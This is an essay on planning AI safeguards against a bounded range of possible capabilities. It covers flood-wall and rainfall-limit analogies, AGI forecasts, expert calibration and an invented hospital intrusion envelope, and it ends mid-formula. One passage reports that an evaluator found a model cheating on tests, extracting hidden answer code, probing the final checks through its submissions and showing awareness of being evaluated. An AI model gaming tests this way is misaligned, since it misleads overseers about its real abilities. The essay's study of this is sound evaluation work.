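# Designing safeguards for a range of possible AI capabilities

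## What planning for a range of capabilities means

Planning for a range of capabilities means choosing safeguards against a threat whose future strength is unknown. The planner sets bounds on what an attacker or a machine might be able to do and looks for measures that work everywhere within those bounds. Nuclear regulators, cryptographers and military staffs have used versions of this method for decades. It is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it is an alternative to forecasting, in which a developer or government estimates how capable AI systems will be by some date and then prepares for that.

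### The terms, in a flood wall and a software fix

A safeguard is a measure that prevents, limits or repairs harm. In the case of AI, the harm comes from an AI system or its misuse. A river town's flood wall is also a safeguard, and whether it works depends on parameters, which are measurable features of the flood such as how high the water rises and how many days it stays high.

A hydrologist who expects the worst flood of the next fifty years to reach 3.2 metres is giving a point forecast, a single best estimate. Another might give a probability distribution, which attaches a chance to every height, such as a 50% chance of passing 3.2 metres, 10% of passing 4, and 1% of passing 5. An envelope is the bounded set of parameter values that the safeguard has to withstand, with no probabilities attached, such as any flood up to 4 metres that lasts up to ten days. The builders may add half a metre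 in case the envelope is wrong, and this extra strength beyond the edge is the margin. A wall is robust if it performs acceptably across the whole envelope, even if a lower and cheaper wall would have been better value for the floods that actually came.

Suppose a hospital's software supplier publishes a security fix. Attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was, and AI tools can help them build a working attack sooner. The hospital's safeguard is its routine for installing fixes, and the parameter that matters most is the delay between publication and the first attack. A point forecast might put that delay at two days by the end of next year, while an envelope might run from two weeks down to one hour. (These figures are invented.) Installing fixes weekly is fast enough only at the slow end of that envelope. Disconnecting the affected machines within minutes and repairing them later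 is fast enough across the whole envelope, but it interrupts some work.

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of the outcomes. The hospital is much closer to deep uncertainty than the town, because it has nothing comparable to the town's century of river gauge records.

### Two orders of work

The familiar approach to planning is to predict and then act. Officials list what might go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each item is, and spend on the items that rank highest. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments generally prepare for AI this way, through risk registers and tests for specific dangerous capabilities.

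Planning for a range of capabilities starts with setting a range for each parameter. The planner then tests each available safeguard against the whole range and notes where it fails. For each failure, the planner either repairs the safeguard or openly decides to accept the gap. The planner considers likelihood late, if at all, to help decide whether a gap is worth closing. The planner also agrees in advance on signposts, which are observations that will trigger a change of plan. Mengesha and colleagues trace this approach to the early and middle 2000s and to a field called decision making under deep uncertainty. Its users include Dutch flood managers and US defence planners.

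The UK's pandemic planning shows how relying on a prediction can go wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. By ordinary standards the forecast was good, since officials expected a pandemic of a respiratory virus and got one, COVID-19. But people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19, and the plan failed because officials had left fixed the share of infections that such people cause. Planning for a range from none to half would have exposed the weakness, but only if somebody had thought to list that parameter, and nothing in the case shows that anybody would have.

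Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, reach a similar position through their work on forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defining AGI roughly as a system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It concludes that policymakers should ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, and it contains no new data, so its value lies in the forecasts it collects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, applies the idea to national strategy. It argues that the United States should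 prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes.

### Envelopes, scenarios and probability distributions

A scenario sets every parameter to a particular value, so a set of scenarios covers separate points, while an envelope also covers everything between them. To build their set, Mengesha and colleagues chose three features for each class of threat, with two possible values each. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI system acted without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

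Sampling of this kind spreads the points widely, but a safeguard that passes at all eight may still fail somewhere between them. This is not a problem if harm grows steadily with every parameter, since a wall that holds back 4 metres of water for ten days will also hold back 3 metres for two. But harm does not always grow this way. A bridge deck, for example, can survive a gale and still oscillate until it collapses in a moderate, steady wind.

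Planning with a scenario makes officials work out practical details that they could skip with an envelope, which only lists parameter limits. If the scenario is that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers, for example, they have to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it could use to order a shutdown.

The strongest rival to the envelope is the full probability distribution, because it holds more information. Let *X* be the height of the worst flood, *D* the damage if water passes over the wall, and *K(h)* the cost of a wall of height *h*. A planner with a distribution chooses the height that minimises

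*K(h) + D × P(X > h)*,

the cost of the wall plus the expected damage. A planner with an envelope looks for the cheapest wall that reaches the envelope's edge plus the margin. Suppose, leaving the margin aside, that a fifth metre of wall costs £4 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in any flood between 4 and 5 metres. On the hydrologist's figures above, the chance of such a flood is 9 per cent. The fifth metre then saves £9 million on average and the town should buy it, which nobody could have learned from an envelope that stopped at 4 metres.

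If a second hydrologist puts the same chance at 1 per cent, the expected saving drops to £1 million and the fifth metre is no longer worth its cost. The town could average the two estimates, get 5 per cent, and build, but it would then be acting on a number that neither expert believes. With good river records, the two experts would eventually agree. Without them, the town's decision depends on which hydrologist it chooses.

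AI experts can disagree widely about what AI will be able to do. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent.

### How far forecasts of AI disagree

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach what it calls an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of the group's forecasters moved their medians, the dates by which they think this is as likely as not to have happened, earlier than they had estimated three months before. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.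 New measurements of AI systems account for part of the change. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he assumed an automated coder would need to complete successfully 80% of the time, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a newly released model had impressed him.

In its AI Futures Project update of August 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and stated its assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, leaving a 20 per cent chance that it comes later.

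Experts on a standing panel expect AGI much later, though their forecasts use a more demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Including the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065.

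The table lists these medians alongside those that Sarma and colleagues report from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and from two surveys of AI researchers.

| Event | Who forecast it | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 (made in April 2026, before the August update) |
| Automated coder | Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 (made in April 2026, before the August update) |
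| AGI, by Metaculus's criteria | Metaculus users | about 2070 (made in 2020) | about 2033 (made in early 2026) |
| Machines that outperform humans at every task | AI researchers | 2060 (made in 2022) | 2047 (made in 2023) |
| AGI, by the panel's definition | Expert panel | no earlier figure | 2050, if before 2100 (made in spring 2026) |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2164 (made in 2022) | 2116 (made in 2023) |

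Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The same survey respondents predicted that full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines could outperform humans at every task, partly because automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Definitions do not explain all of the spread. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model to date the same event, yet their estimates differ by two years. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

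### How earlier forecasts turned out

AGI has not happened, so nobody can yet score forecasts of it. Forecasts on smaller questions can be scored, and most of them underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on forecasting questions) underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI systems. One of these tests, MMLU, covers 57 subjects and was meant to be hard. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent expected of human experts.

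A more recent case involves the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI model completes with 80 per cent success. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation organisation METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasters may still turn out to be nearly right, but only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience with the 50 per cent version of this measure, where a forecast made in mid-January for the whole of 2026 already looked clearly too cautious by early March.

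Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Events have since moved at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, by the AI Futures Project's own grading. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by the middle of 2026, which has not happened as far as the group can tell. FutureSearch, another forecasting group, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

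The Metaculus median is harder to interpret. It moved 37 years closer in about six years. Forecasters who use everything they know should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the early forecasts left something out. It could also reflect a run of surprising news. One series of forecasts is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a planner who had relied on the 2020 median would have been poorly prepared in either case.

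### The case for forecasting

Forecasters can reasonably reply that people can correct a consistent error. If experts keep underestimating benchmark results, they can start the next forecast higher. Metaculus has a good record on the questions that have resolved. Some inputs are also steady enough to use in forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

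Forecasting methods also improve. The AI Futures Project used to estimate when the automated coder would arrive from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It now also uses how much AI speeds up programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company, and the three methods yield similar dates. I would trust that agreement more if separate teams had produced it. The same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards views they already held.

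AI systems may become better forecasters than people. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in February 2026 that the median superforecaster expects AI systems to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes that summary of the survey. It is unclear how far skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. In one tournament, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

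Limited budgets are a more serious problem for planning around an envelope. A hospital that can afford either faster repairs or better backups, but not both, can't choose between them just by knowing that each protects against something inside the envelope. It also needs some idea of which attack is likelier. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own method has a similar limit, since it ranks what governments should be able to do but does not divide the budget. Adding probabilities would fill this gap, but it would also bring back the prediction problem that the method is meant to avoid.

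They also concede that leaving the weights out is not neutral, because choosing which scenarios to include weights them implicitly. Envelopes have the same problem at their edges. The town that stops at 4 metres, and declines to pay £4 million to prevent £100 million of damage, is acting on a forecast that the chance of a flood between 4 and 5 metres is below 4 per cent, even if it has never written that forecast down.

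The envelope still requires prediction, but of a cruder kind, which is an advantage under deep uncertainty. The hospital has to judge whether an attack within one hour is plausible enough to justify paying for protection against it. It does not have to know whether such attacks will begin in 2027 or 2031, unless the safeguard takes years to put in place.

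## How the range is drawn

The hospital needs grounds for judging whether an attack within one hour is plausible, and it must make a similar judgement for every other edge of its envelope. Some of these judgements can rest on physics or old records, and others on little more than opinion. Before weighing these judgements, the planner has to work out which edges the hospital needs.

### The order of work

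The planner begins by naming what the safeguard protects and what counts as failure. Suppose the hospital wants to protect its patient records from an intrusion run by AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. If failure means ward staff lose access to the records for more than four hours, the planner needs to know how quickly an intruder could lock the files. Restoring the files quickly does not help if failure means a copy of the records leaves the building. In that case, the planner needs to know how much data could get out before anyone noticed.

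Only parameters that change the outcome belong in the envelope. To find them, the planner takes one safeguard and moves one parameter from its weakest to its strongest setting while holding the others at middling values. An intruder's skill doesn't affect whether backup tapes on a shelf survive, so the planner drops skill for the tapes but keeps it for a filter that tries to recognise malicious emails. Moving one parameter at a time can mislead, however, because security staff may cope with a hundred slow agents, or with one fast agent, but not with the alarms from a hundred fast ones. Moving parameters in pairs can reveal such combinations, though neither test will find a parameter that nobody has listed.

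The range for each remaining parameter needs a weak end as well as the strong end that planners naturally think about, because a safeguard can fail at either. If a security team takes an hour to respond, an intruder can beat it by locking the files ten minutes after getting in. A slow intruder can also succeed. If a hospital keeps its backups for thirty days and the intruder waits ninety, every surviving copy will contain the intruder's software.

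Next the planner removes combinations that cannot occur, such as a thousand expensive agents on a small budget. The planner should then add the margin, and only once. If five people in turn each add a cautious 20 per cent, the final figure is about two and a half times the original (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), and none of them knows how much has been added in total.

A developer can also add a margin by making its tests easier for the attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its defences against misuse with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. A real attacker might put in far more effort than the red team can, so the company compensates by giving the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a weakened version of them.

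Finally, the planner records where each edge of the range came from and what would justify moving it. Without this record, the reasons can be lost. American dam engineers have worked for decades with a number that nobody can now explain.

### Physical limits and the largest possible storm

A physical limit seems the best source for an upper edge, since neither a storm nor an attacker can exceed one. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed dangerous structures, such as dams and nuclear power plants, around what they took to be such a limit. Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and length of time, at a particular place and season. Engineers calculate the flood that this rain would cause and design the structure to survive it. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would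 probably kill people, and 50 nuclear power plants.

Nobody can calculate the limit from physics alone, so meteorologists begin with a catalogue of great storms. They decide where else each storm could have happened, scale it up to the moistest air that the new place could supply, and draw a smooth curve over the largest results. The scaling rests on a simple formula for rainfall,

*P = E × q × w × D*,

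where *q* is the moisture in the air, *w* the speed at which the air rises, *E* the share of the moisture that falls as rain, and *D* the duration. Old storms left no measurements of *E* or *w*. Meteorologists therefore assume that the worst storms on record already had both near their maximum, and they scale up the moisture alone:

*PMP = P(observed) × q(maximum) / q(observed)*.

Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain from air that held 40 mm of water, at a place where the air can hold 52 mm. The factor is 52/40, or 1.3, so the estimate is 390 mm.

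The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) identifies weaknesses at every stage of this procedure. Moister air also rises faster, so scaling for moisture alone gives too little rain. Recent research suggests that in the most extreme single hours, rainfall increases by 1.5 to 2 times as much as moisture does. In the example, 30 per cent more moisture would then bring 45 to 60 per cent more rain, and the estimate for a one-hour storm should be 435 to 480 mm. Practitioners also cap the scaling factor at 1.5. The National Academies found no clear justification for that value, so an engineer who wanted to change the cap could not tell what it was meant to prevent.

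PMP estimates also depend heavily on a few judgements about geography. In July 1942 a storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours. There were no conventional gauges where the rain was heaviest, and the record figure comes from a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States now depend on whether meteorologists think that storm could have happened there. The official map sets the limit near the western crest of the Appalachians, on the view that such storms cannot cross the mountains. The committee called this view plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it.

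The committee's most basic objection is that rainfall may have no upper limit to estimate. It found no compelling physical or statistical case for one, and storms have exceeded estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP). It therefore proposes redefining PMP as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" for a stated climate period. Rough assessments put the annual chance of exceeding existing estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Somebody would have to choose a figure, and the committee warns that 1 in 10,000 for every high-hazard dam would mean about two catastrophic failures a year.

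The proposal would attach a probability to the edge of the range. Dam engineers had been accepting some chance of a worse flood all along, like the town that stopped its wall at 4 metres, and under the new definition they would have to state it. That chance would still be hard to estimate, because rainfall records cover decades or a century or two, while the storms in question come once in ten thousand years or less often. The committee therefore wants to derive the probabilities from detailed climate simulations.

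Despite its faults, the old method has worked. The National Academies describe failures caused by floods beyond the design standard as "exceedingly rare". This may be due more to the generous scaling at each stage than to any real limit in nature. A planner who leaves a large margin can evidently do well even when the theory is doubtful.

Keeping the edge up to date has been harder. National work on PMP estimates stopped in 1999, and some regions have had no update for more than 60 years. PolicyRisk's *Improving Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates*, a summary of the statute, reports that US law now requires new estimates within six years of the committee's report and at least every ten years after that. According to NOAA's *Project Updates* (2026), the agency responsible expects the first complete sets of simulations by early to mid 2027. Its timeline runs to 2030, but in late 2025 it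 still did not know who would pay for the work after September 2026.

People planning safeguards for AI have fewer physical limits to rely on. The speed of light limits how fast signals can cross a network, but it still allows far more steps per second than hospital staff could follow. Shah and colleagues also see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI systems from exceeding human ability.

### Past extremes and trends

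Planners who cannot find a physical limit often use the worst event on record as the upper end of the range. When they err, they usually set it too low, partly because records have gaps. American surveyors measured the rain from a great storm when it had killed people or wrecked a railway, and river records imply that many comparable storms were never catalogued. Records of cyberattacks probably have similar gaps, because they include an attack only if the victim notices it and is willing to report it.

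Even a complete record would be a weak guide. If the river itself does not change and the years are independent, the chance that the next *m* years bring a worse flood than the past *n* years is

*m / (n + m)*.

If a wall is built to the height of the worst flood in the past century, there is a one-in-three chance of a higher flood within the next fifty years. Similarly, a hospital with three years of reports on AI-run intrusions should expect an even chance of an intrusion worse than any in those reports within the next three years, and a higher chance if attackers keep improving.

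Extrapolation accounts for future improvement by extending a trend beyond the data. Shah and colleagues set their upper edge partly this way. They assume that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales" and leave anything stronger for later. They define the upper edge by inputs rather than dates because AI systems that help with AI research could shorten the time between scales.

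Any extrapolation can fail because the trend may break, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If AI went in one step from present chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, they think they would very likely be unprepared for some major problem. People also tend to trust a trend for too long. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports on an analysis of professional economic forecasts made between 1982 and 2022 by Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It found that forecasters did fairly well in the near term but were overconfident a year or two ahead. An extrapolated range should probably widen faster as it extends into the future than the person drawing it thinks necessary.

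### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

When records are short and trends are doubtful, planners ask experts. An expert's 90 per cent ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten, which is easy to check using questions with known answers. Experts' ranges usually contain it much less often than that.

In *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, Moore describes a study in which chief financial officers of American companies predicted returns on the S&P 500 share index. Their ranges should have contained the actual return about 80 per cent of the time but did so less than a third of the time. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) cites work in which as few as 65 per cent of experts' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), a study of 16,559 economic forecasts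 made since 1968 found that the forecasters were 53 per cent confident but right 23 per cent of the time. Those forecasters were experienced and received regular feedback, whereas someone estimating how fast AI agents could take over a hospital network gets almost no feedback.

These results give a rough idea of how much to widen an expert's range. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the expert's best estimate, an 80 per cent range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, while a range that contains the true value a third of the time extends only 0.43. The finance chiefs' ranges therefore needed to be about three times as wide (1.28 / 0.43). The same calculation for the 95 per cent intervals that contained the true value 65 per cent of the time gives a factor of about two. These factors come from other fields, so they are only a rough guide for AI, but they suggest that widening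 an expert's range by 10 or 20 per cent is unlikely to be enough.

Testing the particular experts is better. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed to do this. Each expert answers the real questions along with some test questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. If a good expert gives 90 per cent ranges for ten test questions, about one of the true answers should fall outside its range. A good expert would have three or more such misses by chance 7 per cent of the time, four or more 1 per cent of the time, and five or more only 0.2 per cent of the time. Because an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, the method also rewards narrow ones, though accuracy counts for much more in practice.

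Planners then have to combine the experts' answers. The obvious method, averaging the ends of their ranges, is wrong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90 per cent range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original, though both experts consider it very unlikely. Combining the experts' full probability distributions spreads the result between 0 and 11.

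If the envelope takes the outermost ends, 0 and 11, adding experts can widen it but never narrow it, so a large panel will produce a wide envelope whether or not its members know anything. Cooke's method limits this problem by giving more weight to experts who did well on the test questions and none to those who did badly. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues compared performance weighting with equal weighting on test questions that had not been used to set the weights, and performance weighting scored better in 42. Cooke was assessing his own method, but he has published the data.

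Experts can also answer some questions better than others. Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. A network engineer can reasonably estimate how quickly software could spread from the hospital's reception desk to its records server. It is much harder to say whether a criminal group will target the hospital, so a planner would do well to ask the engineer only about the software's spread.

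### Budgets

Attackers have to pay for computing, and money often limits them long before physics does. If an attacker runs *n* agents that cost *c* each, on a budget of *B*, then

*n × c ≤ B*.

Suppose the hospital has set separate ranges of up to 1,000 agents and up to £500 per agent. Spending more per agent buys a more capable model and more computing time. The two ranges form a rectangle on a graph of the number of agents against the cost per agent. An attacker at the far corner would run 1,000 of the best agents and spend £500,000. If no plausible attacker has more than £50,000, none can afford this. An attacker with £50,000 could run 1,000 agents at £50 each, 100 at £500 each, or something in between, and the worst cases lie along the curve that joins those points. About two-thirds of the rectangle lies beyond the curve.

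A hospital that designed for the corner, where agents are both numerous and very capable, would spend money to stop an attacker who does not exist. It would also misjudge the threat, because many cheap agents and a few very capable ones may call for different defences. This reasoning holds only if the attacker's budget is a real limit. Someone who runs agents on stolen cloud accounts pays almost nothing for each one, so a planner who excludes the corner should record the assumption that attackers pay for their agents.

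Setting a separate range for each factor can also leave out the worst case, as the rainfall estimates show. Meteorologists combined the strongest updraughts from storms on record with moister air than those storms had. But moister air produces stronger updraughts, so the true worst case lay outside those ranges. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it measured how skilfully single agents work and then assumed that each would be no better when a hundred of them could share what they learn.

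Owners sometimes set the edge of the range according to their budget. A hospital that can afford to withstand 100 agents may find reasons to believe it will never face more than 100. An edge set this way gives no information about attackers, and owners of costly facilities have a strong incentive to set it this way. It is more honest to base the edge on evidence and record that the hospital has decided not to cover the whole range. The hospital spends the same amount either way, but the record lets its future managers see which attacks it left uncovered.

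### Measuring what AI can do now

Even tests of existing systems give a range, although present capability should be the easiest part to determine because anyone with access can test it. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completes tasks of 162 minutes half the time (its 50 per cent time horizon), with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, even though the test went normally.

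METR (2026) caught a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

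METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding these runs discarded data from some of the most informative tasks.

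METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its test has a ceiling, because the tasks take people between a few minutes and about a day. Once a model can solve most of the longest ones, its horizon depends on how the statisticians extend the curve beyond them, and METR describes 270 hours as well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. It did not conclude that the model was extraordinary. Judging by the long-term trend and by other test scores that OpenAI supplied, METR believes that the model's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

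The usual scoring rule fails a model that cheats, which is sensible for METR because it wants to know whether a model can do honest work. But much of what an intruder does is find flaws in the surrounding software, so the rule may understate the ability that the hospital has to worry about. Counting cheating as success gives a higher score, which may overstate the danger because tricking a test program is not the same as breaking into a defended network.

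Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. If a future model misbehaved much less in tests, METR would worry that it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Lower bounds on future technology

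Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular manufacturing, has long argued that some things about future technology are easier to establish than today's technology would suggest. In a method he calls exploratory engineering, the engineer designs a machine that nobody can yet build, using only well-tested physics and leaving generous allowances wherever the details are uncertain. If the design holds up, it sets a lower bound on what future technology will be capable of, and better designs can only raise that bound.

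Spaceflight shows how this works. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed, *Δv*, to the speed of its exhaust, *vₑ*, and its mass before and after burning its fuel:

*Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)*.

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. By the rocket equation, the rocket must therefore start about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes, which is difficult but requires no new physics. In 1903, people could use the equation to work out that chemical fuel was enough to reach orbit, but not to predict that the first satellite would fly in 1957.

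Drexler treats AI similarly. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he replaces prediction with "conditional analysis", which assumes a successful outcome and works backwards to what it would require. He also argues that the broad capabilities of advanced AI are easier to foresee than next year's developments, which depend on which research ideas happen to work and what laboratories are keeping secret. He thinks the order of events in the longer run depends on which developments require others. For example, he expects AI to produce provably secure software before it enables trustworthy systems for verifying agreements between states, since those systems would need such software.

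The argument is stronger for rockets than for AI. Tsiolkovsky could rely on equations that later engineers had no reason to revise, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what a trained AI model will be able to do. Drexler bases his expectations for AI on dependencies and also on present trends, which may not continue. Showing that a technology is possible also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. Nobody has built a factory for atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's own field, although by his account a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed its physical principles in 2006 and called for a research programme.

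A lower bound is still useful for drawing the range. If engineers can show that existing components would allow an attack within ten minutes, the fast end of the range cannot reasonably be set at an hour, whatever the record of past attacks shows. The method does not establish how much faster than ten minutes an attack could be. It also provides little information about when capabilities will arrive, and a hospital deciding what to buy this year needs to know more about the next few years than about the eventual limits of technology.

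### The hospital's envelope

The table sets out a first envelope for the hospital, where failure means the wards lose their records for more than four hours. Only the task lengths and the upper edge for skill come from published sources. The other figures are invented to illustrate the method, and a real hospital would have to replace them.

| Parameter | Low edge | High edge | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
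| Budget for the attack | £50 | £50,000 | Invented. A real hospital could start from the largest ransom it might pay, since a criminal out for profit would not plan to spend more. |
| Agents working at once | 1 | 1,000 | The budget divided by £50, an invented price for the cheapest useful agent. |
| Speed, from entry to locked records | 90 days | 10 minutes | Invented. Any wait beyond 30 days defeats the backups equally, so the exact slow edge matters little. |
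| Task length at 50 per cent success | 75 minutes | 270 hours | Low: the bottom of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since attackers may use older models. High: METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating scored as success. |
| Skill | Can run a published attack unchanged | Matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Low: invented. High: the level of AI that Shah and colleagues plan for. |

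The edges of the range that come from sources are also uncertain. METR measured software tasks, not intrusions, and regards its 270-hour figure as unreliable. Shah and colleagues apply their 99th percentile to a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a system could fall below it overall but still exceed it at breaking into computers.

The high edge for task length is also not a firm limit, because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds at a long intrusion only one time in ten. Twenty independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, chance of at least one success. At £500 each, they would cost £10,000, well within the budget. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places and each failure gives the hospital another chance to notice. But the hospital should not assume that an attacker will fail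 at a task beyond the measured horizon.

The planner now removes the combinations of skill and number that the budget does not allow. If an agent at the top of the skill range costs £500, the attacker can afford 100 of them, so the planner rules out 1,000 agents at that skill level. To add a margin, the planner might double the budget to £100,000, which would pay for 200 of the most skilled agents or 2,000 of the cheapest. The number of agents needs no separate margin because it follows from the budget.

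The corner is outside the range only because 1,000 of the most skilled agents cost too much at the current price of £500 each. An attacker could afford them if the price fell to £100 with the margin included, or to £50 without it. The hospital's record should therefore state the price at which the corner must be put back in the range, and a member of staff should be responsible for checking the current price against it.

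## Choosing a safeguard once the range is set

Once the hospital has drawn its envelope, it will rarely find one safeguard that is best against every attacker in it. A cheap safeguard may be the best value against a clumsy intruder but fail badly against a skilled one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and they can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same costs.

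### Four rules applied to the same costs

Suppose a group of hospitals can buy a light, a medium or a heavy safeguard. The table gives the total cost of each (its price plus the damage that still occurs) against a weak, a middling and a strong attacker. The figures are invented and in millions of pounds. The last three columns show the quantities that the rules compare.

| Safeguard | Weak | Middling | Strong | Highest cost | Greatest regret | Weighted average cost |
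|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 22 | 62 | 62 | 39 | 14.6 |
| Medium | 6 | 9 | 31 | 31 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Heavy | 15 | 16 | 23 | 23 | 12 | 16.1 |

A planner who forecasts a weak attacker looks only at the first column of costs and buys the light safeguard for £3 million. If the attacker turns out to be strong, the group pays £62 million.

Worst-case choice finds the highest cost of each safeguard and takes the safeguard for which that figure is lowest. If *C(s, a)* is the cost of safeguard *s* against attacker *a*, the rule is to choose the *s* that minimises

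*max over a of C(s, a)*.

The statistician Abraham Wald gave this rule its classic form in the 1940s. Here it favours the heavy safeguard, whose highest cost is £23 million. The rule depends only on each safeguard's worst result, so it would still favour the heavy one even if the medium safeguard cost nothing against weak and middling attackers.

Minimax regret compares each safeguard with the best that the group could have bought for the attacker who actually came. The regret is

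*R(s, a) = C(s, a) − min over t of C(t, a)*,

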